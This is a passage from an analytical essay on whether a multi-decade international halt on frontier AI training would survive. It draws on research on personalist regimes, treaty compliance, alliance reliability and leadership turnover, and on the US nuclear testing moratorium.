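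If the pattern carried over, a personalist ruler with idle data centres might become more aggressive towards other countries while still keeping the halt. But the evidence is fragile. Kim's result for highly personalist regimes is significant only at the lenient 10% level, and in one alternative model it just misses even that. Other researchers found that, among latent states, it made no difference whether the leader was a hawk or a dove.

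### Who keeps agreements

Olga Chyzh (2014) tested compliance with treaties more directly by comparing how readily different governments entered international agreements and how often they complied. Most kinds of autocracy differed little from democracies on either count. The exception was personalist rule through a party, which she calls bossism. These governments signed agreements more readily than democracies did and complied with them less often.

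Governments of every type were more likely to sign an agreement with a boss than with a democracy, but less likely to keep it. So even a personalist ruler who complied with a halt could undermine it, if other governments expected him to cheat and began to cheat themselves.

Chyzh's findings support the prediction that personal rule weakens promises, but they raise a problem for the explanation. If rulers break agreements because insiders can't punish them, military strongmen should break theirs too. Yet Chyzh found little or no difference between democracies and the other kinds of autocracy. Ruling through a party the ruler controls may matter in a way the theory leaves out.

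Also in 2014, Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez studied international cooperation more broadly. They argued that democracies cooperate well because their leaders answer to others, their policies are hard to reverse and outsiders can see what they are doing. One-party autocracies have more of these traits than personalist ones, and Mattes and Rodríguez found that they cooperate more. Haggard and Cottiero (2021) cite this article as evidence that authoritarian governments can act together. They study these governments' regional organisations, such as ALBA, which Cuba and Venezuela founded in 2004. Some of these organisations make their members less likely to become democracies, so rulers may cooperate in them to protect their own power. A halt would last longer with such a ruler if it also protected his power.

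### The ruler or the regime

A rival explanation is the ruler's own past. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2013; revised and published in 2015) examined 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. Those who had taken part in a rebellion against the state were 542% more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz reason that people who have risked their lives in a rebellion are more willing to take risks in office. Former rebels also know how easily a government can fall, they argue, so they distrust foreign protection and value independence. Mao feared that countries without the bomb would become "nuclear slaves", and Charles de Gaulle insisted that France provide for its own defence.

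In Arms Control Wonk (2015), the two applied their model to Ukraine in 1994, when it agreed to return the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. The model gave a 9% chance that Ukraine would seek a bomb under President Leonid Kuchma, who had never been a rebel, and a 38% chance under a former rebel. Park (2023), in *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?*, studied some 1,400 leaders from the same period and concluded that college major, social background, and military and international experience also predict who pursues nuclear weapons.

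If a leader's past matters most, personalist regimes are dangerous mainly because former rebels often lead them. A cautious heir would then be less of a threat, and a democracy could elect a former rebel like de Gaulle. But Fuhrmann and Horowitz found their effect after adjusting for the type of regime, and Way and Weeks did not adjust for leaders' pasts, so neither study shows that one explanation replaces the other. Both could be true, because a ruler's character affects policy most where nobody can overrule him. For a thirty-year halt, the type of regime is also the more useful guide, since nobody can know who will be in charge in year twenty.

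### Ambitious but badly run programmes

Another objection is that personalist rulers try for dangerous weapons more often but are bad at building them. Jacques Hymans argues that leaders who treat the state as their own property ruin the professional standards that scientists need. He points out that successful nuclear programmes begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, and later ones about seventeen. Many of the later attempts were in such states.

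Braut-Hegghammer found that weak oversight did more harm to the Libyan and Iraqi nuclear programmes than interference from above. Some of Libya's nuclear staff stayed away from work because of the commute, and others took second jobs, so laboratories stood empty when the programme was supposed to be growing. During a conflict with Egypt in 1977, the programme's Egyptian employees effectively went on strike for better conditions. Iraqi scientists kept working on the technologies they preferred even when these produced nothing. Iraq still came close to a breakthrough before the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its programme. Saddam Hussein had split up the Iraqi state to control it, but Gaddafi did more damage by dismantling Libya's.

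Incompetence therefore depends on how badly a ruler has damaged the state. Way and Weeks count Stalin's Soviet Union as personalist, although it had a highly developed bureaucracy. It tested a bomb in 1949, four years after its programme began by their data, with the help of American designs supplied by Soviet spies. Mao's China needed about nine years. Rulers like these would threaten a halt more than another Gaddafi would.

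### Libya gives up its programme

Gaddafi also showed how quickly one man can renounce a weapon. After months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors. Within weeks American planes were flying nuclear equipment out of the country. Gaddafi did not have to persuade a legislature, and his generals could not veto the decision.

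Gaddafi's decision to give up Libya's nuclear programme is weaker evidence for trusting autocrats than it first appears. According to Braut-Hegghammer, the programme was failing and Gaddafi was already trying to rejoin the world economy, so he gave up little. Libya had also been secretly violating the NPT for decades. And because Gaddafi could change policy so freely, he could have restarted the programme later.

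In 2011, rebels with NATO air support overthrew Gaddafi and killed him, which made it harder to persuade other rulers to give up their nuclear programmes as he had. Saddam Hussein's nuclear programme had also ended before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and an Iraqi court had him hanged in 2006. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* warns that authoritarian leaders may now have a personal interest in keeping their nuclear ambitions. A ruler asked to give up advanced AI would want to know that he wouldn't be overthrown too, and other governments would struggle to convince him.

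### What carries over to AI

Most personalist states lack the engineers, chips and reliable power supply to build a system beyond today's best on their own. Libya's experience suggests that money doesn't make up for a broken state.

They could still break a strict halt cheaply. At the speeds and prices given earlier for small clusters, a thousand H100 chips would cost about $31 million and could reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the MIRI draft in under two weeks. Most governments could afford that. The resulting model would probably be weaker than ones already in use, so the immediate danger would be small, but the violation could lead other parties to doubt that the halt was working.

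The argument from incompetence is weaker if a ruler can steal or buy an AI model instead of building one. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it still had to assemble thousands of delicate centrifuges and keep them running. An AI model is a file of numbers, so whoever copies it has the finished system and needs only enough chips to run it.

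Yet as long as the major powers kept the halt, thieves would find nothing more advanced than the models that existed when it began. A ruler could catch up with everyone else by theft, but to go further he would need his own researchers and chips, and his regime's incompetence would matter again. That incompetence would matter less over time. If training methods kept improving, he would need fewer chips, and a stolen model that could write and test software could do some of the work that went undone in Libya because staff were absent.

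For now, the greater danger is a personalist ruler in a country that already has the chips, the engineers and a working state. China is the only autocracy that comes close to building frontier systems by itself, so the case against one-man rule depends heavily on how far Xi Jinping has concentrated power.

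## The case that interests matter more than the type of government

On a third view, even Xi's hold on power matters less than what China would gain by resuming AI development and what it would lose if others found out. Governments of every type sign agreements that suit them and leave when their circumstances change. Its proponents expect a democracy and an autocracy in the same position to behave much alike, and they suspect that some governments look reliable mainly because their promises were easy to keep.

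### Why alliances end early

In *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun (2006) followed 304 two-member alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. About a third ended when a member violated the terms, and a quarter when the members replaced the alliance with a new agreement. They reasoned that leaders sign only alliances they consider worthwhile, so if a leader leaves early, something has probably changed. Leeds and Savun compared each member's circumstances in each year with those when it signed.

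If either member's share of world power had changed by more than a tenth (for example, from 20% to just over 22%), the risk of an early end was 88% higher. A drop of more than 30% in the outside threat to either member raised the risk by 62%, although this result lost statistical significance when Leeds and Savun used a different threshold.

Both changes could weaken a long halt. The United States and China are unlikely to keep the same shares of world power for thirty years, and the one that gained might see less need for the agreement. The outside threat would be AI itself, and after fifteen quiet years leaders might take it less seriously, partly because the halt had worked.

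Even so, Leeds and Savun found that the risk of an alliance ending in violation was 55% lower when its members were democracies. Only about 21 of the alliances (7%) joined two democracies, so this estimate is less reliable than it looks. The risk of violation was also 62% lower when the agreement covered cooperation outside military affairs, which suggests that tying a halt to trade might help it last.

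### Democracies in peaceful regions

Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, attribute the apparent reliability of democracies as allies to their location. Democracies cluster in peaceful regions, where their allies rarely need help, so their promises are seldom tested. Peace may also come before democracy. A state that fears no neighbour can keep a smaller army and let power spread, while a threatened state tends to concentrate it. If a study treats democracy as a separate cause, the effect it finds may therefore come from peaceful borders instead.

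An alliance between two democracies may have lasted only because nothing ever threatened it. To account for this, Nieman and Gibler modelled the type of government and the surrounding threat together, using data on how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001. Their related paper, *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, used a split-population logistic model, which assumes that the data mix two populations, one of which has little or no chance of experiencing the outcome. The model estimates which population each case probably belongs to and, at the same time, what drives the outcome among the cases that could experience it.

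Nieman and Gibler found that allies were more likely to break their commitments in dangerous surroundings. Once they accounted for this, democracies were no more reliable than other governments. In an earlier, unpublished version of the article, Gibler and Nieman (2019) also found that alliances meant to deter an attack were particularly unreliable. As an example of how little shared democracy can matter, they cite France, which had a treaty with democratic Czechoslovakia but agreed at Munich in 1938 to let Hitler take part of it. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds estimated in 2025 that states had violated about a third of the alliances invoked in wars over the past two centuries.

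The United States and China are each other's main rivals, so a halt between them would begin in the kind of environment where Nieman and Gibler find promises weakest. Democracies' record with friendly neighbours would then be a poor guide to how Washington would treat an agreement with Beijing. The comparison is limited, though, because keeping an alliance in a dangerous region can mean going to war, which a halt would never require.

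### What a good compliance record proves

Nieman and Gibler's argument is part of a wider dispute about whether agreements change behaviour at all. The best-known debate is about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) rules. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, while members that have not can keep existing restrictions under transitional rules.

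In 2000, Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments than those that had not, even after she adjusted for economic circumstances. She concluded that the legal commitment had changed their behaviour, partly because governments wanted to protect their reputations. She also found that democracies complied less often than other governments, apparently because voters pressed for restrictions in hard times.

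Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that Simmons might have the cause wrong. The IMF encouraged countries to lift their restrictions before they accepted Article VIII, so most countries that accepted it were already able and willing to comply. Because some of that willingness doesn't appear in economic data, von Stein built a statistical model to correct for unobserved reasons for signing. She found that the treaty mostly screened for countries already inclined to comply, and that the commitment itself had little power to constrain them.

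Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in the same year that a treaty can both screen and constrain, and that von Stein's correction relied on strong assumptions. They matched countries that had accepted Article VIII with similar countries that had not, and still found an effect. But matching accounts only for differences that researchers have measured. If a government's private willingness to open its economy drove both its acceptance of Article VIII and its compliance, the matched pairs would still differ in that willingness.

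Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that compliance is often high because treaties require little. Their argument rests on the depth of an agreement, which they defined as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement needs little enforcement because nobody gains much by breaking it. In a deeper one, each party gains more by cheating while the others comply, so the punishment has to be heavier to deter it.

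The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own emissions target, so in that important respect it requires little. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more, since the United States, Britain and Japan had to scrap battleships they had built or begun. It held until Japan left at the end of 1936 after two years' notice. Fourteen years is fairly long for an arms agreement among rivals, but it is less than half of a thirty-year halt.

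The MIRI draft would set its ceiling below training runs that companies had already completed, so the parties would give up a lot from the first day. A ceiling a thousand times higher would at first require them to give up much less. Under either ceiling, the parties would give up more each year, because a company that would have trained a slightly better model in the first year might have trained a vastly better one by the tenth. Good compliance in the early years would therefore be weak evidence that the parties would comply later.

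### Democracies that promise less

If democratic leaders suffer more than autocrats for breaking a promise, they have reason to be careful about what they promise. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2015) looked for this caution in the texts of 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003. About a third committed the members only to consult one another in a crisis. Under one such agreement, in 1912, British and French military staffs made joint plans, but neither government promised to fight.

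The more democracies an alliance included, the more likely it was to commit its members only to consult each other. The predicted probability was 20% for an alliance with no democracies, 35% where half the members were democracies and 55% where all were. These figures control for the threat the members faced, how similar their interests were, the number of members and whether any was at war.

Democracies that did promise to fight more often limited the circumstances in which they would have to. When the United States joined the Southeast Asian defence treaty of 1954, it restricted its duty to communist aggression so that it would not have to defend Pakistan against India. The evidence for this second pattern is thinner, because few defence pacts had only democratic members.

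These findings help explain why researchers disagree about democratic allies. In 2003, Leeds found democracies less likely to break their commitments in wartime, but in 2004 Gartzke and Gleditsch found the opposite. Leeds counted only wars that triggered the terms of the treaty. Gartzke and Gleditsch, in their main analysis, counted any war that involved an ally, so a democracy could seem unreliable for staying out of a war it had never promised to join.

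American negotiators could treat a halt the same way. They might ask for a higher ceiling, military exemptions, an easy exit or a short term, such as the five years Finke proposed. Such an agreement would be easier to keep, but it might not stop the systems that worry its supporters.

Chiba and colleagues also conclude, more hopefully, that a government that expects to be punished for breaking its word will sign a demanding agreement only if it is confident of keeping it. Its signature is therefore stronger evidence that it will comply than the signature of a government that expects no punishment. If the Senate approved a strict halt, China could reasonably take that as evidence of serious intent. The evidence would weaken with time, because senators can judge American interests for the next few years much better than for the next thirty.

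### Whose interests count

People within a country often want different things from the same agreement. Xinyuan Dai's 2006 model of when democracies comply has two domestic groups, one that gains if the government complies and one that loses. The government wants to be re-elected, so how fully it complies depends on each group's electoral leverage, meaning how much its votes affect the government's survival, and on how well each group can tell what the government is doing.

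In Dai's model, elections make the government more responsive to people who are well informed and whose votes matter. Elections therefore make compliance more likely when those people gain from it and less likely when they lose from it. This result fits the mixed findings on democracies better than a general claim that democracies are reliable or unreliable.

In the United States, a halt would hurt Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for training, as well as AI developers such as OpenAI and Google, and investors in these companies. It would also hurt the electricians and builders who work on data centres and the towns that count on the centres' tax revenue. Most of these groups would know fairly precisely what the halt cost them, and they have money to spend on elections. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch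 Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments to oppose strict AI regulation.

Everybody would gain if the halt prevented a catastrophe, but translators, illustrators and junior programmers would also gain by facing less competition from new systems. The unions of American actors and screenwriters, which struck in 2023 partly over AI, could campaign for the halt. These groups have more votes than Nvidia and OpenAI do, but they are scattered across parties and districts, and few of their members would choose a president on this issue alone. They would also find it hard to tell how much the halt had helped them. A translator can't see which work she kept because nobody built a better model, and existing systems would still be taking some of it.

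Dai's model suggests ways to shift this balance. If inspectors published their findings, supporters of the halt could learn that a government was loosening the rules before the damage was done. A government could also compensate some of the losers, such as towns that had planned on data centres. The Montreal Protocol had an advantage because American manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals expected to profit from the substitutes. AI developers could keep selling their existing models during a halt, but they would have no comparable new product.

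### The landmine ban

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, and no member had left it before 2025. Russia never joined, and its forces laid mines on a vast scale after invading Ukraine in 2022. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal because of the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also planned to leave.

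| | Joined | Parliamentary vote to leave, 2025 | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | 66–14, 16 April | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 107–0, 8 May | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 81–1, 4 June | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 157–18, 19 June | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 413–15 in the lower house, 25 June | 20 February 2026 |

Changes of government explain little of this. Donald Tusk was prime minister of Poland when it ratified the convention and again when it left. In Finland, the National Coalition Party led both the government that joined and the one that withdrew. Large majorities in all five parliaments decided that a promise they had considered safe had become dangerous.

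Finland, at least, had taken the promise seriously. It had stayed out of the convention for over a decade because its army relied on mines to defend a long border with Russia, and after joining, it destroyed about a million of them. But the Russian threat did not lead every neighbor to leave. Norway, which has a much shorter border with Russia, stayed in the convention.

The five countries that left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, followed its withdrawal procedure, which requires six months' notice. But if a country is at war when the notice expires, it can't leave until the war ends. Ukraine, the country with the strongest reason to want mines, was therefore unable to leave. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention, which the treaty doesn't provide for. Countries might respond the same way to an AI halt that barred exit during an emergency.

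The five governments left partly because their likely enemy had never given up the weapon. A halt that bound both the United States and China would avoid that problem at first, but the problem would return if a third country moved ahead or if either side suspected the other of cheating. A party to a halt could also act faster than Finland did, because it would still have its chips in place, while Finland had to start again without its old stockpile.

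All five countries that withdrew were democracies, so the withdrawals can't show whether an autocracy facing the same threat would have behaved differently. Way and Weeks made that kind of comparison for nuclear weapons and found that personalist regimes sought them more often, which is evidence against the view that only a country's interests matter. Someone who holds that view could reply that a personalist ruler has unusual interests, such as protecting himself from his own generals. But he has those interests because of the way he rules, so anyone who makes this reply gives up much of the claim that the type of government doesn't matter.

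## Whether agreements survive a change of leader

Changes of government had little to do with the withdrawals from the landmine ban. If that is typical, elections threaten an AI halt less than their critics think. Political scientists have mostly tested whether agreements outlast leaders by checking whether countries break alliances after a new leader takes over.

### New leaders and old alliances

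A new leader doesn't always bring new interests to power. George H. W. Bush succeeded Ronald Reagan with the same party and much the same voters behind him, while Bill Clinton came in four years later with a different party and different voters. For *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) collected data on when leaders came to power with support from different groups in society than their predecessors had. Using alliances between 1919 and 2001, they tested whether such changes led countries to abandon two-member alliances before their scheduled end.

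When the groups supporting a leader changed, nondemocracies were more likely to break alliances early, but democracies were not. After the 1979 revolution, for example, Iran's new rulers cancelled the Shah's defence agreement with the United States. Spain's Socialists opposed joining NATO in 1982 and won an election that autumn, but in 1986 their leader, Felipe González, campaigned in a referendum to stay in the alliance and won.

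The result is evidence against the central claim of the critics of elections, because it comes from testing the effect of changes of government directly, which Gartzke and Gleditsch did not do.

Their failure to find an effect in democracies doesn't prove there is none. If Nieman and Gibler are right that democracies mostly have allies in peaceful regions, a new democratic government may often keep an alliance because doing so is a small burden. The finding for nondemocracies also doesn't mean that every succession is dangerous. When one party official succeeds another, the new leader usually has the same party's support. The risk rises when power passes to a different group, as it can after a coup or a revolution.

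### Votes, sanctions and trade

Alliances rarely end, so they show only large changes of policy. Votes in the United Nations General Assembly can show smaller ones, because governments take positions there on dozens of resolutions a year. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, found a similar pattern in these votes. A country's votes tended to shift when a new leader had different supporters from their predecessor's, but they shifted less in democracies.

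An autocrat who depends on a small group can adopt that group's foreign policy, and his successor may depend on a group that wants something else. A democratic leader needs support from a much larger share of the population, including some people who voted for his predecessor. Leeds and Mattes (2022) argue in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* that democratic rules for choosing leaders and making policy reduce the incentive and the opportunity to change course. They found this pattern in alliances, UN voting and economic sanctions. Their study covers leadership transitions between 1918 and 2018, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*.

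Trade was the exception, with both democracies and nondemocracies more likely to change policy when a leader with different supporters took over. One plausible reason is that the winners and losers from trade policy know who they are. A steel producer can tell what a tariff is worth to it, but few voters can say what they gain from a defence pact.

A halt would probably resemble trade policy in this respect, since chip makers and AI developers would know what they were losing. Governments might still treat it as a security matter, with military and intelligence officials defending it from one administration to the next. In that case, the steadiness Leeds and Mattes found in alliances would be a better guide.

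*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, an interview with Mattes (2023), discusses how this research applies to the United States after power passed from Obama to Trump to Biden. Most American commitments survived those elections, so the exits from the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal don't refute a finding about averages. But a partner considering a halt would care less about the average commitment than about the ones on which Republicans and Democrats disagreed.

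Matthew DiLorenzo and Bryan Rooney asked whether outside conditions limit how much new leaders change policy. They found that changes of leader affected UN votes consistently across a wide range of international conditions, according to Old Dominion University. This suggests that a country's policy depends on its leader as well as its interests. But a leader who can easily change a UN vote may find it much harder to leave an agreement that protects his country.

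### Binding the next government

A government that expects its successor to disagree can try to limit its successor's options. *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment* (Mattes 2012) compares two kinds of alliance. A defence pact commits a country to close military cooperation with its ally, while a consultation pact leaves a later government much more freedom.

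Mattes argued that governments would choose a defence pact when they expected to lose power soon, their likely successors viewed the alliance differently, and the disadvantages of binding the country were not too great. Data on alliances from 1945 to 2003 supported her argument.

An international commitment can outlast domestic opposition, as West Germany's membership of NATO did. Konrad Adenauer's government joined in 1955 despite the objections of the Social Democrats, who feared that membership would prevent German reunification. By 1960 the party had accepted the alliance, and when it entered government in 1966 it kept the country in NATO. By then West Germany had built its army within the alliance, and leaving would have meant rebuilding its whole defence.

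Mattes's argument seems to conflict with Chiba and colleagues' finding that democracies prefer limited promises. Both can be true, because a leader may avoid a promise he doubts his country can keep, but sign a strong one if he trusts his own judgement and distrusts his rivals'.

A president who wanted a halt to survive a rival's election could ask for fixed limits on computation, a long notice period for withdrawal and a supporting statute, rather than a promise to consult before large training runs. The other government might take these demands as a sign that the president was serious, or that he expected his successor to want out. Rules strict enough to bind successors would also be harder to relax if researchers solved alignment early.

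### Punishing the leader instead of the country

Elections could even strengthen a promise, if foreign governments retaliate against the leader who broke it. McGillivray and Smith worked out this idea in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000), using a prisoners' dilemma, where each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. The players meet repeatedly, so each can punish the other later.

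McGillivray and Smith suppose that each country receives 3 points a year if both keep an agreement and 2 if neither does. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. To show how their formulas work, we can use a discount factor of 0.3, which means that a point next year is worth 0.3 of a point today.

In the first case, the victim of cheating ends cooperation with the whole country for good. With a discount factor of 0.3, a country that keeps the agreement gets 3 points every year, worth 3 / (1 − 0.3), or about 4.29, today. A country that cheats gets 4 points now and 2 in each later year, worth 4 + (0.3 × 2) / 0.7, or about 4.86, so it cheats. Under this punishment, the two countries can cooperate only if the discount factor is at least 0.5.

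If the cheated country refuses to cooperate only while the leader who cheated is in office, his citizens can restore cooperation by replacing him. This gains them one point a year from next year on, worth about 0.43 points today. They will replace him if they lose less than that by doing so, as they might in an election. Holding office is worth 10 points a year to the leader. If he cheats, he gets 14 points this year, but afterwards only the 3 points a year that everyone gets once his successor restores cooperation.

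| Discount factor 0.3, office worth 10 points a year | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Country that would lose the other's cooperation for good | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Leader whom citizens would replace for cheating | 18.57 | 15.29 |
| Leader whom nobody can replace | 18.57 | 19.14 |
| Leader who must leave office after this year anyway | 14.29 | 15.29 |

The replaceable leader keeps the agreement because he wants to keep his job. With these values, he would do so at any discount factor above 1/11 (about 0.09). McGillivray and Smith point out that voters may be pleased that he cheated and still remove him, because removing him lets them keep the gain and restore cooperation.

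The threat of losing office also helps when the temptation to cheat suddenly grows. If cheating would bring 10 points instead of 4 in one year, punishing the whole country deters it only if the discount factor is at least 0.875. By the same formula, a leader who feared for his job would resist at a discount factor as low as about 0.41. That would matter for a halt, because the reward for resuming development would probably grow over time.

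*The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* considers agreements of varying depth between governments that can misread each other's actions. Leaders who are easy to replace can commit to deeper and more reliable cooperation, because they would lose their jobs if caught breaking an agreement.

Real governments sometimes behave as the model predicts. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein did not enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered his son Abdullah money and trade, although Jordan's policies had barely changed. Evidence that voters punish a cheating leader is harder to find, partly because leaders who fear that punishment avoid cheating. McGillivray and Smith suggest the British prime minister John Major as an example. His party lost about 15 points of support after he took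 Britain out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992, but voters may have blamed him only for a failed economic policy.

### Where the model breaks down for a halt

McGillivray and Smith's result requires both leaders to be replaceable. If one is not, the two countries still need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to cooperate. American elections would therefore do little to make a halt with China more stable, unless China's party elite could remove its leader without great difficulty.

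The last row of the table raises a problem for the United States too, because a second-term president has no further term to lose. If foreign governments forgive his successor, nothing in the model deters him from cheating. China could respond by holding his party responsible and withholding cooperation from the party's next president as well. McGillivray and Smith leave open whether to hold a leader, a party or a whole bureaucracy responsible.

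The larger difficulty is that in the model a new leader can start again. After the citizens replace the cheat, cooperation is worth 3 points a year, as before. In a halt, a president who permitted a forbidden training run would leave his successor a more capable AI model. The successor could delete it, but China could not be sure that nobody had copied it, and the researchers would still know how to build another.

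A breach that did lasting damage would also give voters less reason to replace the leader. If restored cooperation were worth only 2.5 points a year instead of 3, they would replace him only if they lost less than about 0.21 by doing so, half the earlier figure. If the breach destroyed the agreement's value altogether, the leader would know that voters had nothing to gain by replacing him.

Some violations could be reversed. A training run slightly above the MIRI draft's ceiling would do little immediate damage, and inspectors who caught it within days could have it stopped. Leader-specific punishment could deter violations like this one. It would deter least where a single run could produce a system that nobody can control, because no later election could repair the damage.

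### Three decades without American nuclear tests

The longest relevant case of restraint is the United States' halt on nuclear testing, which it could have ended at almost any time. It conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month pause, which George H. W. Bush signed into law despite his objections. Bill Clinton extended the pause and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. George W. Bush opposed the treaty but kept the moratorium. Barack Obama, Donald Trump in his first term, and Joe Biden kept it too. The White House changed parties six times between 1993 and 2025.

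The American record on nuclear testing does not fit well with the earlier suggestion that informal American promises break first. The test ban treaty has never entered into force. A 1992 law banned American tests after 1996 unless another country tested, and that ban lapsed when India tested in 1998. The moratorium still lasted longer than the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved almost unanimously.

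Self-interest explains much of the success of the halt in nuclear testing. The United States has conducted over a thousand nuclear tests and China has announced 45, so a general stop preserved an American lead in knowledge. Experts interviewed for *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and catch up. American scientists could also keep their weapons working through computer simulations and "subcritical" experiments, explosions that don't start a nuclear chain reaction. By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's measure, this was a fairly shallow promise for the United States.

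An election can end a moratorium, as one did in France. The Socialist president François Mitterrand suspended French nuclear tests in 1992. Jacques Chirac, a conservative with different supporters, took office in May 1995 and announced within a month that tests would resume. France carried out six, then stopped for good in January 1996 and signed the test ban treaty that September. It could return to its commitment because its tests had not made a later ban pointless.

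### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons. His energy secretary soon said that the tests would involve no nuclear explosions. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) reported that he also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the claims "outright lies" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing.

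DiNanno said China had used decoupling, which means setting off a device inside a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, later cited data from Kazakhstan showing a magnitude 2.75 event on that date. According to TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges*, he saw very little possibility that it was anything but an explosion. Yeaw added that the United States would return to testing on an "equal basis" with its rivals, but without huge blasts in the atmosphere. He did not say when.

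The organisation that monitors the test ban could not confirm the charge. Dnes.bg's *Наистина ли Китай тества ядрени оръжия?* reported that the organisation's sensors recorded two small seismic events twelve seconds apart, both too weak for it to identify the cause. Its network is designed to detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so it could have missed a much smaller test. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, also found no sign of an explosion in public seismic data. He told NPR that the treaty never defines an explosion, and that China and Russia may think it allows very small nuclear chain reactions.

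Since then, Washington has pressed China in private and tried to improve its own detection. In September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report on quiet talks about China's growing arsenal and its compliance. Around the same time, the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a decoupled test, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that in early October the administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites.

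A change of president alone doesn't explain the American threat to resume nuclear testing, since Trump had kept the moratorium throughout his first term. By 2026 his officials were accusing China of cheating, and New START had expired. Critics of elections can reply that Biden's government did not threaten to test, even though it accused Russia of secret low-yield tests in 2024.

China has kept a declared moratorium on nuclear testing since its last announced test in July 1996. It signed the test ban treaty that year but has not ratified it, according to Fox News' *US nuclear testing debate reignites after State Dept alleges China nuclear test*. The moratorium has lasted under Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping, but all three led the same party, so we can't tell from this record what would happen if a different group took power. If the State Department's allegation is true, China broke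 its promise in Xi's eighth year as leader, without a change of leader. If it is false, China has kept its promise for thirty years, even though it had more to learn from new tests than the United States did.

### How much carries over to a halt

Alliances and test moratoria are promises that later leaders inherit, as a halt would be. They differ in what they require and in the effects of a breach.

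| | Alliance | Testing moratorium | Halt on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a government must do | Consult or fight when a crisis comes | Explode no nuclear devices, while other weapons work continues | Stop training and research at home and admit inspectors |
| Who gains at home if it breaks the promise | Taxpayers and soldiers whom it spares a war | Mainly weapons laboratories | AI developers, chip makers and their investors |
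| How easily others see a breach | Easily, once a war begins | Easily for large tests, with difficulty for small ones | Fairly easily for large training runs, with difficulty for research |
| Whether a later leader can repair it | Often, by renewing the alliance, unless the ally has been defeated | Largely, as France did in 1996 | Only if nobody has yet built a much more capable system |

The nuclear testing moratorium is the closer parallel, because it and a halt on frontier AI both require governments to refrain from something that might give them an advantage. But stopping tests in Nevada did not cost any American industry billions of dollars a year, so presidents faced little pressure to resume. A president would face more pressure to end an AI halt from the start.

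A new president could keep the nuclear testing moratorium by doing nothing, but to keep a halt on frontier AI he would have to pay for inspectors, prosecute companies that broke the rules and update the list of forbidden methods. A president who disliked the halt could leave posts empty and cases unopened without ever giving notice of withdrawal. Leeds and colleagues counted alliances that governments ended early, so their reassuring result for democracies would not capture a halt that weakened in this way.

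## Open withdrawal and secret violation

American presidents announced their withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the Paris Agreement months ahead, so the other parties could plan for them. But if a government secretly violates a halt, its partners keep holding back while it advances. How much the designers of a halt should worry about elections or one-man rule depends on whether open withdrawal or secret violation does more damage, and on whether some kinds of government hide more violations than others.

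### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969, Richard Nixon ended the American programme to build biological weapons, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The British draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in April 1972, had no inspectors.

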